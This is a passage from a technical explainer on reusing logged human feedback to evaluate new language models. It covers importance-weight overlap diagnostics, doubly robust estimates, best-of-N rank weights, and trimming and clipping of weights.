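Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion is the expected value of this share, $Q_n$, over repeated samples, and they suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. A single log gives just one draw of $Q_n$, which can vary a lot. But the share depends only on the weights, so a developer who still has the logging model can generate many more sets of answers, compute the share for each set and average the shares, without asking anyone to rate the answers. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that a small expected share is necessary for the estimate to have converged. They also proved that it is sufficient for certain families of distributions, and they give a heuristic argument for other cases.

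The Pareto tail index, k, describes how quickly large weights become rare. In the tail, the chance that a weight exceeds $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-1/k}$. At k = 0.5, a weight twice as large is four times as rare, and at k = 1 it is only twice as rare. The variance of the weights is finite if k is below 0.5. Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, estimate k by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the M largest of S weights, where M is the smaller of 0.2S and 3√S, rounded down. They then replace those M weights with evenly spaced quantiles of the fitted curve, which makes the estimate more stable at the price of some bias. They treat the result as reliable only if

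$$\hat k<\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}S},\;0.7\right).$$

The threshold for k is 0.5 for 100 answers, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,000. The same rule gives the minimum number of logged answers for a given k as $10^{1/(1-k)}$, which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7 and 10 billion at 0.9. According to the release notes of *loo 2.10.1*, a Stan statistics package that computes k, versions of the paper from before 2022 used fixed cut-offs of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 regardless of sample size. In one of those versions, Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) also warn that the effective sample size of unmodified weights is highly unreliable once k exceeds 0.5.

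The index k is useful even where theory guarantees a finite variance. Vehtari and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a distribution whose weights had an upper limit, and increased the number of dimensions. By 128 dimensions, only a few samples had weights noticeably above zero. At 1,024, the limit was about 2 × 10^77, too high to matter in practice. The estimated k rose above 0.7, which revealed the problem. For long answers, then, a proof that the weights are bounded does little to show that the estimate is reliable.

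### What a log cannot reveal about itself

All these checks use only the answers in the log. Suppose training has moved the new model 40 nats away and the log has 1,000 answers. If the log-weight is roughly normal, the average weight will typically be around 10^−8. The inverse propensity estimate and its estimated standard error are then both close to zero, because every term in the average is tiny. If ratings run from 0 to 1, a developer would notice that the estimate is implausibly low. But if they are centred on zero, as they often are in training, the same result looks like a precise finding that the new model is average.

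Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that this failure is general. The usual variance estimate is

$$v_n=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i r_i^2w_i^2-\frac{\hat V^2}{n},$$

where $\hat V$ is the inverse propensity estimate. A common practice is to declare convergence when $v_n$ drops below some tolerance ε. Their theorem states that for every ε there is a sample size, no larger than $\varepsilon^{-2}2^{1+\varepsilon^{-3}}$, at which $v_n$ falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This size is the same for every pair of distributions and all ratings whose root mean square is at most 1. But the sample size that accurate estimation really needs can be as large as one likes, depending on how far apart the distributions are. A test that passes at a fixed size regardless of that distance can't be a test of convergence.

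The theorem is useless as a practical bound, since at ε = 0.1 the sample size can be as large as 2 × 10^303. The binomial example shows that the problem arises in logs of ordinary size. If every rating is 1, the correct value is 1. With 1,000 logged answers, the estimate is typically about 0.2 and its estimated standard error about 0.1. The true standard deviation is 53, nearly all of it due to answers that a log of this size almost never contains. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran the example with up to a million samples and found the estimated error misleading and unstable, whereas the largest weight's share correctly indicated the problem at small sample sizes. They suspect, but have not proved, that variance estimates for self-normalised averages may fail in the same way. They also expect a KL divergence estimated from the logged weights to be unreliable, because it is an importance-weighted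 average too.

A statistic that measures how even the importance weights are can fail to detect poor overlap. Suppose the logging model chooses evenly among a million answers, while the new model gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the other half evenly over the rest. A log of 1,000 answers will miss the favoured one 99.9% of the time. When it does, every logged answer has a weight of 0.5, so the weights are perfectly even although the log lacks the answer that the new model gives half the time.

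The table gives typical results for 1,000 logged answers in three cases of failure.

| Check | Healthy value | A, B and C (C never logged) | Binomial example | One hidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | near 1 | 0.7 | about 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Estimated standard error of the mean weight | small | 0.02 | about 0.1 | 0 |
| Effective sample size | at least 100 | 550 | about 5 | 1,000 |
| Largest weight's share | below 0.01 | 0.002 | about 0.4 | 0.001 |
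| Pareto k | below 0.67 | no tail to fit | roughly 1.7 | no tail to fit |

Effective sample size, the largest share and k all detect the binomial failure, where a few logged answers come from the edge of the new model's range. They don't detect the other two failures, where the log contains nothing from the relevant region. Only the mean weight detects all three, but many analysts rescale the weights to average 1 before computing anything else, which removes this evidence.

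Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that a distribution of the hidden-answer type would also produce a misleading k. They call such examples artificial and report that they haven't met one in their simulations and applications, except with very small samples. Those applications were mostly in Bayesian statistics, and such distributions may arise more often with fine-tuned language models. Training can turn a phrase that the base model almost never produced into a common opening. If half the answers now begin with it while the rest keep their old proportions, the logged weights will look just like those in the last column.

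Landesberg and Narayan found a related problem with real models. Their log contained answers by Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. They used it to evaluate the same model with a different system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the user's message), a larger Llama model, and a deliberately unhelpful model. The raw effective sample size was below 1% in all three cases. They then replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depended only on the score a cheap automated judge gave each answer. The effective sample size rose to between 82% and 95%, but with GPT-5's scores taken as the true quality, the resulting estimates ranked pairs of models correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smoothing had made the weights more even without adding any answers to the log. An effective sample size is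 therefore evidence about overlap only when it is computed from the raw weights, not from smoothed or clipped ones.

### Sampling from the new model

A developer can check overlap directly by drawing fresh answers from the new model, computing their probabilities under the logging model, and counting how many the log could have contained. This is practical for language models because, as Landesberg and Narayan point out, generating text takes few resources and only grading it takes many. Importance sampling, by contrast, was designed for targets that are hard to sample from, and Chatterjee and Diaconis assume that a practitioner knows too little about the target to compute the KL divergence.

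The average log-weight of these fresh answers estimates the KL divergence without the instability of reweighting. If the divergence is 10 nats and the log-weight is roughly normal, 100 fresh answers are enough to estimate it to within about half a nat.

A more useful number is the share of fresh answers that are too improbable under the logging model to be in the log. When the model picks from a few discrete choices, such as which tool to call, a fixed probability floor works well. For example, any choice with a logging probability below 1 in 1,000 will be scarce in a log of 1,000 records. Long texts always have tiny probabilities, so their floor should be relative, and the developer counts the fresh answers whose weight exceeds some limit c.

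We can choose c from the size of the log. Let s be the share of the new model's output with weights above c. The logging model gives each of these answers less than 1/c of its probability under the new model, so it gives all of them together less than s/c. A log of n answers therefore contains fewer than ns/c of them on average. Setting c = 10n makes that less than a tenth of one answer, so the log almost certainly has no direct evidence about this part of the output. With 10,000 logged answers, c is 100,000, which is a log-weight of 11.5 nats. If the log-weight is normal, about 2% of the output lies beyond c at a KL of 5 nats, 37% at 10 nats and 91% at 20 nats. When ratings run from 0 to 1, not knowing the ratings of these answers leaves the true average uncertain over a range of width s, as with answer C.

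This check finds the hidden answer easily because half of the fresh samples are that answer, and its weight is about 500,000, above the limit of 10,000. It also finds exact failures if the developer applies the logging model's truncation at every token and assigns zero probability to any answer that uses a deleted token. But it can miss rare behaviour. If none of 300 fresh answers exceeds the limit, the developer can be 95% confident only that the missing share is below 1%. The overall share can also be small even if every answer to one type of prompt is new, so it helps to compute the share separately for each type.

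Landesberg and Narayan propose a diagnostic called target-typicality coverage, which combines both directions. They compute the new model's average surprisal (negative log-probability) per token for each of its own answers, and set a cut-off that 90% of those answers meet. Coverage is the percentage of logged answers that meet the same cut-off. It was 19% for the larger Llama, 26% for the unhelpful model and 49% for the changed system prompt. They recommend at least 70% before relying on logged data.

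Low coverage is a clear warning, but high coverage is weak evidence of overlap, because a bland logged answer can have low surprisal under the new model without resembling anything it would write. By the paper's formula, coverage of 19% would on its own only double the standard error, yet the paper reports inflation by factors of 24 to 61. Most of the inflation must come from mismatch among the answers that meet the cut-off. The changed system prompt had the largest inflation even though it had the best coverage of the three.

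Developers who can't compute probabilities can train a classifier to distinguish logged answers from fresh ones. The limit on classifier accuracy from D'Amour and colleagues has a counterpart for the one-sided overlap that evaluation needs. If no weight exceeds W and the two groups of answers are the same size, no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − 1/(2W). An accuracy of 95% therefore means that some weights are at least 10, and 99% means that some are at least 50. Both groups must come from the same prompts, or the classifier may learn to recognise the prompts instead. Poor accuracy doesn't show that overlap holds, since a better classifier might succeed.

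### Overlap by meaning

A classifier can distinguish the new model's outputs from the logged ones with 99% accuracy just because the new model uses bullet points. Exact-string weights can also exaggerate differences, because they treat two wordings of one answer as unrelated. Suppose the logging model uses one wording 98% of the time and another 2%, and training reverses the proportions. The second wording then has a weight of 49. If people don't care about the wording, the two can be treated as a single answer with a weight of 1, and every logged rating of it is usable.

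In *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xie and He (2026) develop this idea for recommendation systems that pick a set of items one at a time. The order affects the probability of the sequence but not the reward, so they merge all orders that lead to the same set and weight the sets. Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders but only 1,024 subsets, so working through the subsets makes their exact calculation feasible.

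Nobody can list all the ways of phrasing a paragraph, so for free text a developer has to approximate overlap. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each answer from the new model, the developer finds the nearest logged answer to the same prompt and records the distance. If most new answers have a close neighbour, the log may be informative even though every exact string is new. Alternatively, the developer can cluster answers from both models and compare how often each model's answers fall into each cluster. The ratio of those frequencies is the cluster's weight. Merging answers into clusters can never increase the KL divergence between the two models' answer distributions.

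This approach also assumes that, within a cluster, the new model's answers would earn the same average rating as the logging model's. We can't test this from the log, because it contains only the logging model's answers. The assumption fails if the new model gives the same advice in a more flattering tone that raters like, or if the embedding places a correct dose next to a wrong one. Tamano's method needs a comparable assumption in a different setting, where overlap fails given a user's current situation but holds given an earlier one. The method is unbiased only if the reward model's error doesn't vary with the current situation once the earlier situation and the action are fixed.

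Landesberg and Narayan's unhelpful model is a case in which such an assumption failed. Their judge's score is a very coarse summary of meaning, since all answers with the same score, or with the same score and length, count as equivalent. For most of their models, the relation between judge score and true quality learned from the log still held on average. But the unhelpful model's answers were 0.31 worse, on a 0-to-1 scale, than their judge scores implied. Overlap in scores did not prevent this error, because the same score corresponded to lower quality for this model than it had in the log. Landesberg and Narayan discovered the error only by obtaining quality labels for some of the model's own answers.

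### Missing and wrong propensities

Every check that uses weights depends on the propensities. If nobody recorded them, the best remedy is to rescore the logged answers with the saved logging model, using the original system prompt, temperature and truncation. But Landesberg and Narayan found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this scoring for their chat models, and that only one host of open models did so reliably.

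The measured effective sample size can be low even when two models overlap completely. Landesberg and Narayan tested a clone of the logging model, with the same prompt and a different random seed. All its weights should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but they measured 26%. They suspect mismatched tokenisation, random variation in the hosting service and differences between generating and scoring. If the errors in the log-weights are roughly normal, a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per answer would produce that figure. Errors of this size also undermine the mean-weight check. If they average zero on the log scale, they nearly double the mean weight, which would raise it from 0.5 to about 1 in the hidden-answer example and hide the lack of overlap. Because of these errors, Landesberg and Narayan can't tell how much of their poor ranking results came from bad propensities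 and how much from lack of overlap.

A clone test is a sensible first step with any log. The developer treats the logging model as the new model and computes the weights from the recorded propensities. Any substantial departure from 1 indicates an error in the data.

Small mistakes in the sampling settings can have large effects. Suppose an answer consists of 200 choices between two words, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 each time. At a temperature of 0.7, the sampler uses about 0.88 and 0.12 instead. If the log came from a temperature of 0.7 but the developer computes its propensities at 1.0, even a new model identical to the logging model appears to differ from it. Each common word multiplies the weight by 1.10 and each rare one by 0.61. A typical answer has a weight of about 80, and the expected weight is about 2,000. Correct propensities never give an expected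 weight above 1, so the mean-weight check will expose this mistake.

A wrong system prompt can do as much damage. In Landesberg and Narayan's data, changing only the system prompt cut the raw effective sample size to 0.6%, compared with 26% for the clone. A developer who scores old answers with today's system prompt may distort the propensities by that much and blame fine-tuning. The same problem arises when a provider updates a model partway through logging, because each answer's probability must come from the version that wrote it. Running the clone test separately for each week of the log can show when the change happened.

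When the logging model is no longer available, the weights can only be estimated. Estimates work best for a few discrete options, like the tools and styles in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, where the weights stayed moderate and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. But such weights can't be used to evaluate the wording of the messages. For whole answers, the classifier that separates logged from fresh text can supply approximate weights. If it was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an answer a probability p of being fresh, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). These estimates are least reliable where overlap is worst. A classifier trained on a thousand logged answers can't distinguish a weight of 10,000 from one of 10 million, and it will usually give a finite weight to an answer that the logging model could never have written.

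## Can old feedback be used to score a new model?

A developer whose log passes the checks can try to estimate the new model's average rating without collecting new ratings. The inverse propensity and self-normalised estimates use only logged ratings. A developer with a reward model can also use the direct estimate. The new model generates new answers, the reward model predicts how people would rate them, and the average prediction is the estimate. The direct estimate needs no propensities and has little variance, but if the reward model's predictions for the new model's answers are too high or too low on average, the estimate is wrong by the same amount.

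The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct estimate and uses the logged ratings to measure and remove the reward model's error. It is the standard method in off-policy evaluation, and most attempts to reuse feedback on language models build on it.

### A prediction and its correction

Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the reward model's predicted rating. With $m$ fresh answers $y'_j$ from the new model, to prompts $x'_j$, and $n$ logged answers with ratings $r_i$ and weights $w_i$, the doubly robust estimate is

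$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat r(x'_j,y'_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\bigl(r_i-\hat r(x_i,y_i)\bigr).$$

The first term is the direct estimate. The second is an inverse propensity estimate of the reward model's average error on the new model's answers. The reward model should not be trained on the ratings in the second term, because it would fit them too closely and its errors would look smaller than they are. An analyst with a single log can split it into parts and predict the ratings in each part with a reward model trained on the others.

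For a single prompt, the expected value of the estimate is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,\hat r(y)+\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0}\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\hat r(y)\bigr)=\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0}\pi(y)\,r(y)+\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)=0}\pi(y)\,\hat r(y).$$

The reward model's errors, however large, cancel on every answer that the logging model could have given. On other answers the errors remain, because the logged feedback cannot correct them.

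In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, suppose the reward model predicts 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The direct estimate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.79. Based on the log, A's true mean is 0.5 and B's is 1.0, so the correction tends to 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the corrected estimate tends to 0.87. This is the known 0.6 from A and B plus the predicted 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 from C. If C's true mean is 0, the true value is 0.6 and the estimate is too high by 0.27. The inverse propensity estimate is the special case in which the reward model predicts 0 for every answer, so C contributes 0 to it.

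The name "doubly robust" refers to a guarantee that the estimate is right on average if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. Correct propensities are enough only under overlap. In the example, the propensities are correct, but the estimate is still wrong unless the reward model happens to be right about C.

Where overlap holds, the correction improves precision as well as accuracy, because the weights multiply prediction errors instead of whole ratings, and a good reward model's errors are smaller. If every rater gives A exactly 0.5 and B exactly 1.0, the standard deviation of the terms is about 0.70 for the inverse propensity estimate and about 0.17 for the correction.

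When overlap holds in theory but the log contains few of the answers the new model would typically give, the correction is very small. If the reward model underrates every answer by 0.1, the correction equals 0.1 times the mean weight. In the binomial example, 1,000 logged answers typically have a mean weight of about 0.2, so the correction removes 0.02 of the error and leaves 0.08. At a KL divergence of 40 nats, it removes nothing. More generally, *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that if the mean weight is at most $a$ in nearly all logs, the correction in those logs is at most $a$ times the reward model's largest error.

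Like the inverse propensity estimate, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased in theory only because rare logs produce enormous corrections. In an ordinary log, its failure is even harder to notice. The inverse propensity estimate falls towards zero, while the doubly robust estimate falls back on the reward model's average prediction, which looks reasonable, and its standard error is also misleadingly small. A developer should therefore report the mean weight next to the estimate, since it shows how much of a constant error in the reward model the log could have corrected.

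Dividing the correction by the total weight instead of $n$ removes a constant error completely, even when the weights are tiny. But this method assumes the reward model is as wrong about the missing answers as about the logged ones. In the three-answer example, it would add the average error on A and B to C's predicted rating, raising the estimate from 0.87 to about 0.90.

### Lists and sets of answers

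*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* was an early attempt to apply these estimates to preferences between language model answers. The logging model picks K of L candidate answers and ranks them, and a person then reranks them from best to worst. A model's value is the probability that it ranks the person's favorite answer first.

The paper assumes that people rank answers according to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logistic preference model to lists. A person picks each answer as the best with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks the next from the rest in the same way. The direct estimate fits these scores to the logged rankings and predicts how often the new model's first answer would win. The inverse propensity estimate multiplies each logged success or failure by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole ordered list.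 The doubly robust estimate combines the two as above.

Ordered lists waste information, because the person's ranking depends on which answers are in the list and not on the order in which the model put them. Suppose the log contains the list (Y, X) and the person preferred X. The ordered estimate records a failure for that one order. But the same record also shows that the list (X, Y) would have been a success. The paper therefore weights by the set S of answers shown, and replaces the logged success or failure with the probability that the new model would have put the preferred answer $a^*$ first:

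$$\frac{\nu(S)}{\nu_0(S)}\;p(a^*\mid S),$$

where $\nu$ and $\nu_0$ are the new and logging models' probabilities of showing that set. With seven candidates and K = 7, there are 5,040 possible orders but only one set, so every weight is exactly 1.

The paper calculates $p(a^*\mid S)$ by dividing the answer's probability by the total probability of the answers in $S$. This matches the paper's scheme for drawing lists when the list contains every candidate, but is approximate for shorter lists. If a list contains two of three candidates, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the formula gives a 63% chance that the new model puts the likelier one first, while the scheme for drawing lists gives 58%.

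The synthetic experiments used seven candidates, 3,000 logged lists and 50 repetitions, each with five new policies made by adding noise to the logging policy. When the reward model had the right form, the doubly robust estimate with set weights was the most accurate, followed by the version with ordered lists. Ordinary inverse propensity weighting was the least accurate when K = 7. Adding noise to the reward model's inputs made the direct estimate less accurate than the weighted ones, while the doubly robust estimates lost less accuracy.

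The language model experiment used 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven answers by popular models. Microsoft's Phi-3 served as the logging model, and the models evaluated were mixtures of Phi-3 and Meta's Llama 3. With lists longer than two, the set-weighted inverse propensity estimate did best, followed by both doubly robust estimates, which had almost identical errors. Ordered inverse propensity weighting did worst at every list length. For pairs, the direct estimate worked well because each answer usually had close to a 50% chance of being the better one, so predicting 0.5 every time was nearly right and the weights only added noise.

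These results are weak evidence about free-form text, because the method removes much of the support problem. It takes the L most frequent answers to a prompt and divides each answer's probability by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the Nectar experiment, the seven answers therefore get a combined probability of 1 under both Phi-3 and Llama 3, even if a model's original probability of writing any of them was 10^−30. The estimate for Llama 3 shows how it would choose among seven texts by other models, not how people would rate what it writes. The method suits a product that chooses from a short list, such as a set of prepared replies.

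### Score ranks instead of text probabilities

Best-of-N sampling is a more realistic case in which the support problem is mild, since no weight can exceed N. In October 2026 Schweisthal and colleagues developed a doubly robust estimate for this case that needs no text probabilities. The weight depends only on the rank of an answer's score, so a developer can estimate it by sampling more answers from the logging model and counting how many score lower.

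With M extra answers, of which $\ell$ score lower than the logged one, and no ties, the estimated weight is

$$\hat w=N\,\binom{\ell}{N-1}\Big/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$

The fraction is the chance that N − 1 answers drawn from the pool all score lower than the logged answer. The estimate is right on average for any pool of at least N − 1 answers. With N = 256 and a pool of 511, a logged answer that outscores the whole pool has a weight of 256. Each pool answer that scores higher than the logged answer roughly halves that weight, to 128, 64 and so on.

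The main test used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The logging models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3.5 4B, and two existing reward models supplied the scores. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers to each of 3,973 problems. In each of 500 repetitions, they revealed whether one randomly chosen answer per problem was correct and used the other 511 as the pool. The reward was based on an exact match with the known solution. This gives a reliable true value for comparison but leaves out the disagreements and biases of human raters.

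With N = 1, every problem counts equally and the effective sample size is the full 3,973. Raising N to 256 cut it to about 25, and raising N to 512 cut it to about 10. If the ranks were known perfectly, the expected size would be the log size divided by the average squared weight, which is $n(2N-1)/N^2$, or 31 at N = 256. Estimating the ranks from only 511 competitors makes the weights more uneven and lowers the expected size to about 23. The measured 25 is close to this, so a different set of problems would not have helped. At N = 512, where a logged answer is compared with the entire pool, only about 20 of the 3,973 problems (0.5%) had any weight.

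The table shows the results at N = 256 for the six combinations of logging model and scoring model. Each result estimates the proportion of correct answers, with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

| Estimate | Absolute bias | Root mean squared error | Interval width | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.013 to 0.097 | 0.013 to 0.097 | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0% |
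| Inverse propensity | 0.001 to 0.010 | 0.156 to 0.198 | 0.63 to 0.74 | 92% to 95% |
| Doubly robust | 0.002 to 0.008 | 0.040 to 0.102 | 0.13 to 0.36 | 75% to 90% |

The direct estimate had the lowest root mean squared error in all six combinations, although Schweisthal and colleagues describe the doubly robust estimate as the most accurate. The doubly robust estimate is nearly unbiased and has much narrower intervals than inverse propensity weighting, but its correction added noise that was larger than the direct estimate's bias. The main problem with the direct estimate is that its intervals were too narrow. They were less than 0.01 wide and never contained the true value. The intervals from inverse propensity weighting don't overstate precision, but they are nearly useless because they cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

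The doubly robust intervals are too narrow at large N, probably because they depend on a few heavily weighted problems. Suppose the reward model gives the best-scoring answer a 90% chance of being correct. If that answer has a weight of 256 and turns out to be wrong, it lowers the estimate by 256 × 0.9/3,973, or about 0.06. If the log happens to contain no such failure, the estimate is too high and its standard error is too small.

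A bad reward model can also make the doubly robust estimate less precise than inverse propensity weighting. In a synthetic test with 24 possible answers, Schweisthal and colleagues gave the reward model large errors on rare, poor answers that the scoring function favoured. At N = 256, the direct estimate was off by 0.369, while the inverse propensity weighting and doubly robust estimates were off by 0.003 or less. The doubly robust intervals were wider than those of inverse propensity weighting, at 0.455 against 0.377, because the prediction errors varied more than the rewards.

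### Choosing N without doing harm

Developers usually evaluate in order to make a decision, in this case which N to use. A larger N raises the winning score but may lower accuracy if the scoring function is flawed. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy is risky because the estimates are noisiest for the largest values of N, and the highest of several noisy estimates is often highest by chance.

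The Safe Improvement rule compares each N with N = 1, which is the logging model itself. For each candidate, it computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement,

$$\hat\Delta_N-c\,\frac{\hat\tau_N}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\Delta_N$ is the estimated improvement and $\hat\tau_N$ is the standard deviation of its terms. A simulation sets $c$ high enough for the bounds on all candidates to hold together 95% of the time. The rule picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. In large samples, it does worse than the logging model at most 5% of the time.

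Schweisthal and colleagues tested the rule 100 times per combination, counting a choice as harmful if it lowered accuracy on 1,319 separate test problems. With OASST, the older of the two scoring models, always using N = 256 lowered accuracy for the stronger logging models, by 1.5 percentage points for Qwen and 0.5 for Llama.

| Estimate and logging model | Harmful choices, highest estimate | Harmful choices, Safe Improvement | Safe Improvement with N = 512 allowed |
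|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity, Llama | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverse propensity, Qwen | 77% | 1% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, Llama | 53% | 12% | 24% |
| Doubly robust, Qwen | 73% | 14% | 33% |

The rule helps a great deal, but with the doubly robust estimate it exceeds its 5% limit because its bounds come from intervals that are too narrow. Allowing N = 512, where the effective sample size is about 10, roughly doubles the harm. A developer who wants the guarantee should therefore exclude values of N for which the log's effective sample size is very small.

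A cautious method can also miss some of the available improvement. With the better scoring model, Skywork, a large N always helped and no estimate led to a harmful choice. Using N = 256 raised Llama's accuracy by 15.9 points. Safe Improvement achieved 14.1 of those points with the doubly robust estimate but only 8.9 with inverse propensity weighting, because the wide intervals from that estimate made the method stop at smaller values of N.

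The method extends to human preferences, although Schweisthal and colleagues have not tested this. Suppose the log contains pairs of answers that the logging model wrote independently, and we want to estimate how often a best-of-N answer would beat an ordinary one. The ordinary answer comes from the same distribution as the logged answers, so its weight is 1 and the pair's weight equals the best-of-N weight. Using pairs usually squares the required log size, but it does not in this case.

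### Tests with human preferences

Human preference data can also rank models without any weights on texts. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, treat each model as a single item and ask how often people prefer one to another. For models $j$ and $k$, the doubly robust estimate of the win rate is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)+\frac{s_{i,jk}}{\pi_{jk}(x_i)}\bigl(y_{i,jk}-\hat\mu_{jk}(x_i)\bigr)\right].$$

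Here $\hat\mu_{jk}$ is the predicted chance that people prefer model $j$ to model $k$, and $y_{i,jk}$ is 1 if the person preferred $j$ and 0 otherwise. The indicator $s_{i,jk}$ is 1 if someone compared the two models on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_{jk}$ is the probability of such a comparison. A language model judge can help with the predictions, and the human choices correct its errors.

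In synthetic tests with 1,000 to 3,000 records, 95% intervals based on predictions alone contained the true scores 5% to 20% of the time, compared with 85% to 97% for the corrected intervals. Frauen and colleagues then applied the method to 32,980 prompts and 20 models from Chatbot Arena. The resulting rankings largely agreed with a previously published ranking, and the uncorrected intervals again had almost no width.

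Overlap is much easier to achieve here because the pair of models varies, not the text. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If the site chose pairs evenly, each pair would appear on about 174 prompts and no weight would exceed 190, however long the answers were. But every model in the ranking must have taken part in comparisons. A newly fine-tuned model has never appeared in the log, so its probability of being compared was zero and the estimate is undefined. The method makes good use of feedback on models that people have already seen, but it can't use that feedback to score a new one.

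Xiang and colleagues used people's choices between other models' answers in Chatbot Arena to predict how often GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo would win against a pool of opponents, then compared the predictions with the actual human choices. The predicted ratings came from a group of small language models used as judges. The researchers had no text probabilities, so they estimated the weights with a classifier.

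Inverse propensity weighting missed GPT-4's win rate by 0.414 on average, and the doubly robust estimate missed it by 0.088. Weighting all logged errors equally did just as well, with an error of 0.086. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.065 with estimated weights and 0.075 with equal ones. The human choices helped correct the judges' average bias, but the estimated weights added little.

Their own method, OTROPE, chooses the weights by similarity of meaning. It turns prompts and answers into embeddings, then matches the logged answers to the new model's answers so as to minimize a total penalty that grows with the distance between matched answers. Because the weights can take any values that sum to 1, the exact solution assigns each new answer's whole share of the weight to the nearest logged answer. In practice, a smoothing term spreads that share over several nearby logged answers. OTROPE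 then corrects the judges' prediction using their weighted errors on the logged answers. The error dropped to 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

This is the best evidence so far that old human feedback can help score a different model. The method assumes that the judges make similar errors on answers with similar embeddings, which can't be checked from the log for answers unlike any it contains. Its advantage over simpler methods also varies. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embeddings with word counts, the ordinary doubly robust estimate tied with OTROPE in one of four comparisons and beat it in another. An error of 0.05 in a win rate is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but successive versions of one model may differ by less than that.

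Landesberg and Narayan also found that weighting contributed little. They treated GPT-5's scores as the true quality. A direct estimate from fresh answers and a calibrated judge ranked pairs of models correctly 94.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for the doubly robust version, which adds weighting. They conclude that the weighted part added noise instead of information because there was so little overlap.

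Logged ratings from real products can also be biased when users choose the model themselves. A reader who likes short answers may pick a terse model and also rate it highly, so the model's average rating reflects who chose it. *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, by Jin and Syrgkanis, shows that a small experiment with randomly assigned models can remove this bias. The experiment measures how people rate given outputs, and rerunning each model on stored prompts shows which outputs it would produce. Together these determine each model's value, provided its outputs lie within the range the experiment covered. The large log can make the estimate more precise, but the comparison is valid without it.

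## What do trimming and clipping do to the answer?

A few very large weights can dominate an inverse propensity or doubly robust estimate, so analysts usually limit them. Trimming drops the records with those weights, and clipping keeps the records but caps their weights. Both make the estimate vary less from one log to another. However, trimming changes the population that the estimate describes, while clipping leaves the population unchanged but biases the estimate.

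An example makes the costs easy to follow. Suppose a log has 1,000 answers, of which 990 are of a common kind with a weight of 0.5 and a rating of 0.6. The other 10 are of a rare kind, with a weight of 50.5 and a rating of 0.2. The rare kind makes up 1% of the log but 50.5% of the new model's output. The weights average exactly 1, so the inverse propensity and self-normalised estimates agree:

$$\frac{990\times0.5\times0.6+10\times50.5\times0.2}{1000}=0.398.$$

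We assume these proportions are exact, so the true value is 0.398. The effective sample size is about 39, well below the usual threshold of 100 for a log of this size, so many analysts would cap the weights.

### Trimming by propensity

Trimming comes from studies of treatments, where a person's propensity $e(x)$ is the chance of treatment given their characteristics $x$. Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, worked out which people to keep in order to estimate an average effect as precisely as possible. Under some conditions the best choice depends only on the propensity, and for many distributions a simple rule comes close to it: keep everyone with

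$$0.1\le e(x)\le 0.9.$$

Dropping data can increase precision because the variance of a group's estimated effect is proportional to $1/(e(1-e))$ divided by the group's size, where $e$ is the propensity. Suppose half the people in a study are men with a propensity of 0.5 and half are women with a propensity of 0.01. The formula of Crump and colleagues gives a variance of 52.5σ²/N for the overall effect and 8σ²/N for the effect on men alone, where N is the number of people in the study and σ² is the variance of the outcome. Dropping the women cuts the variance by a factor of more than six, but the result is the effect on men only.

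Crump and colleagues also applied their method to well-known data on job training, where it dropped 2,363 of 2,675 people and reduced the calculated variance by a factor of 160,000. They say that they have no particular interest in the people who remain, and that they change the target because the data can't support precise conclusions about the original one. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024), a review of four decades of work on the same problem, concludes that when overlap is poor, trimming often matters more than the choice of estimator.

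Overlap weights are a smoother alternative to a cut-off. They count each kind of person in proportion to $e(1-e)$, which Crump and colleagues found gives the most precise weighted average effect under the same conditions. A treated person gets a weight of $1-e$ and an untreated person a weight of $e$, so no weight exceeds 1. The estimate describes people who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. In the example with men and women, the men would get about 96% of the weight.

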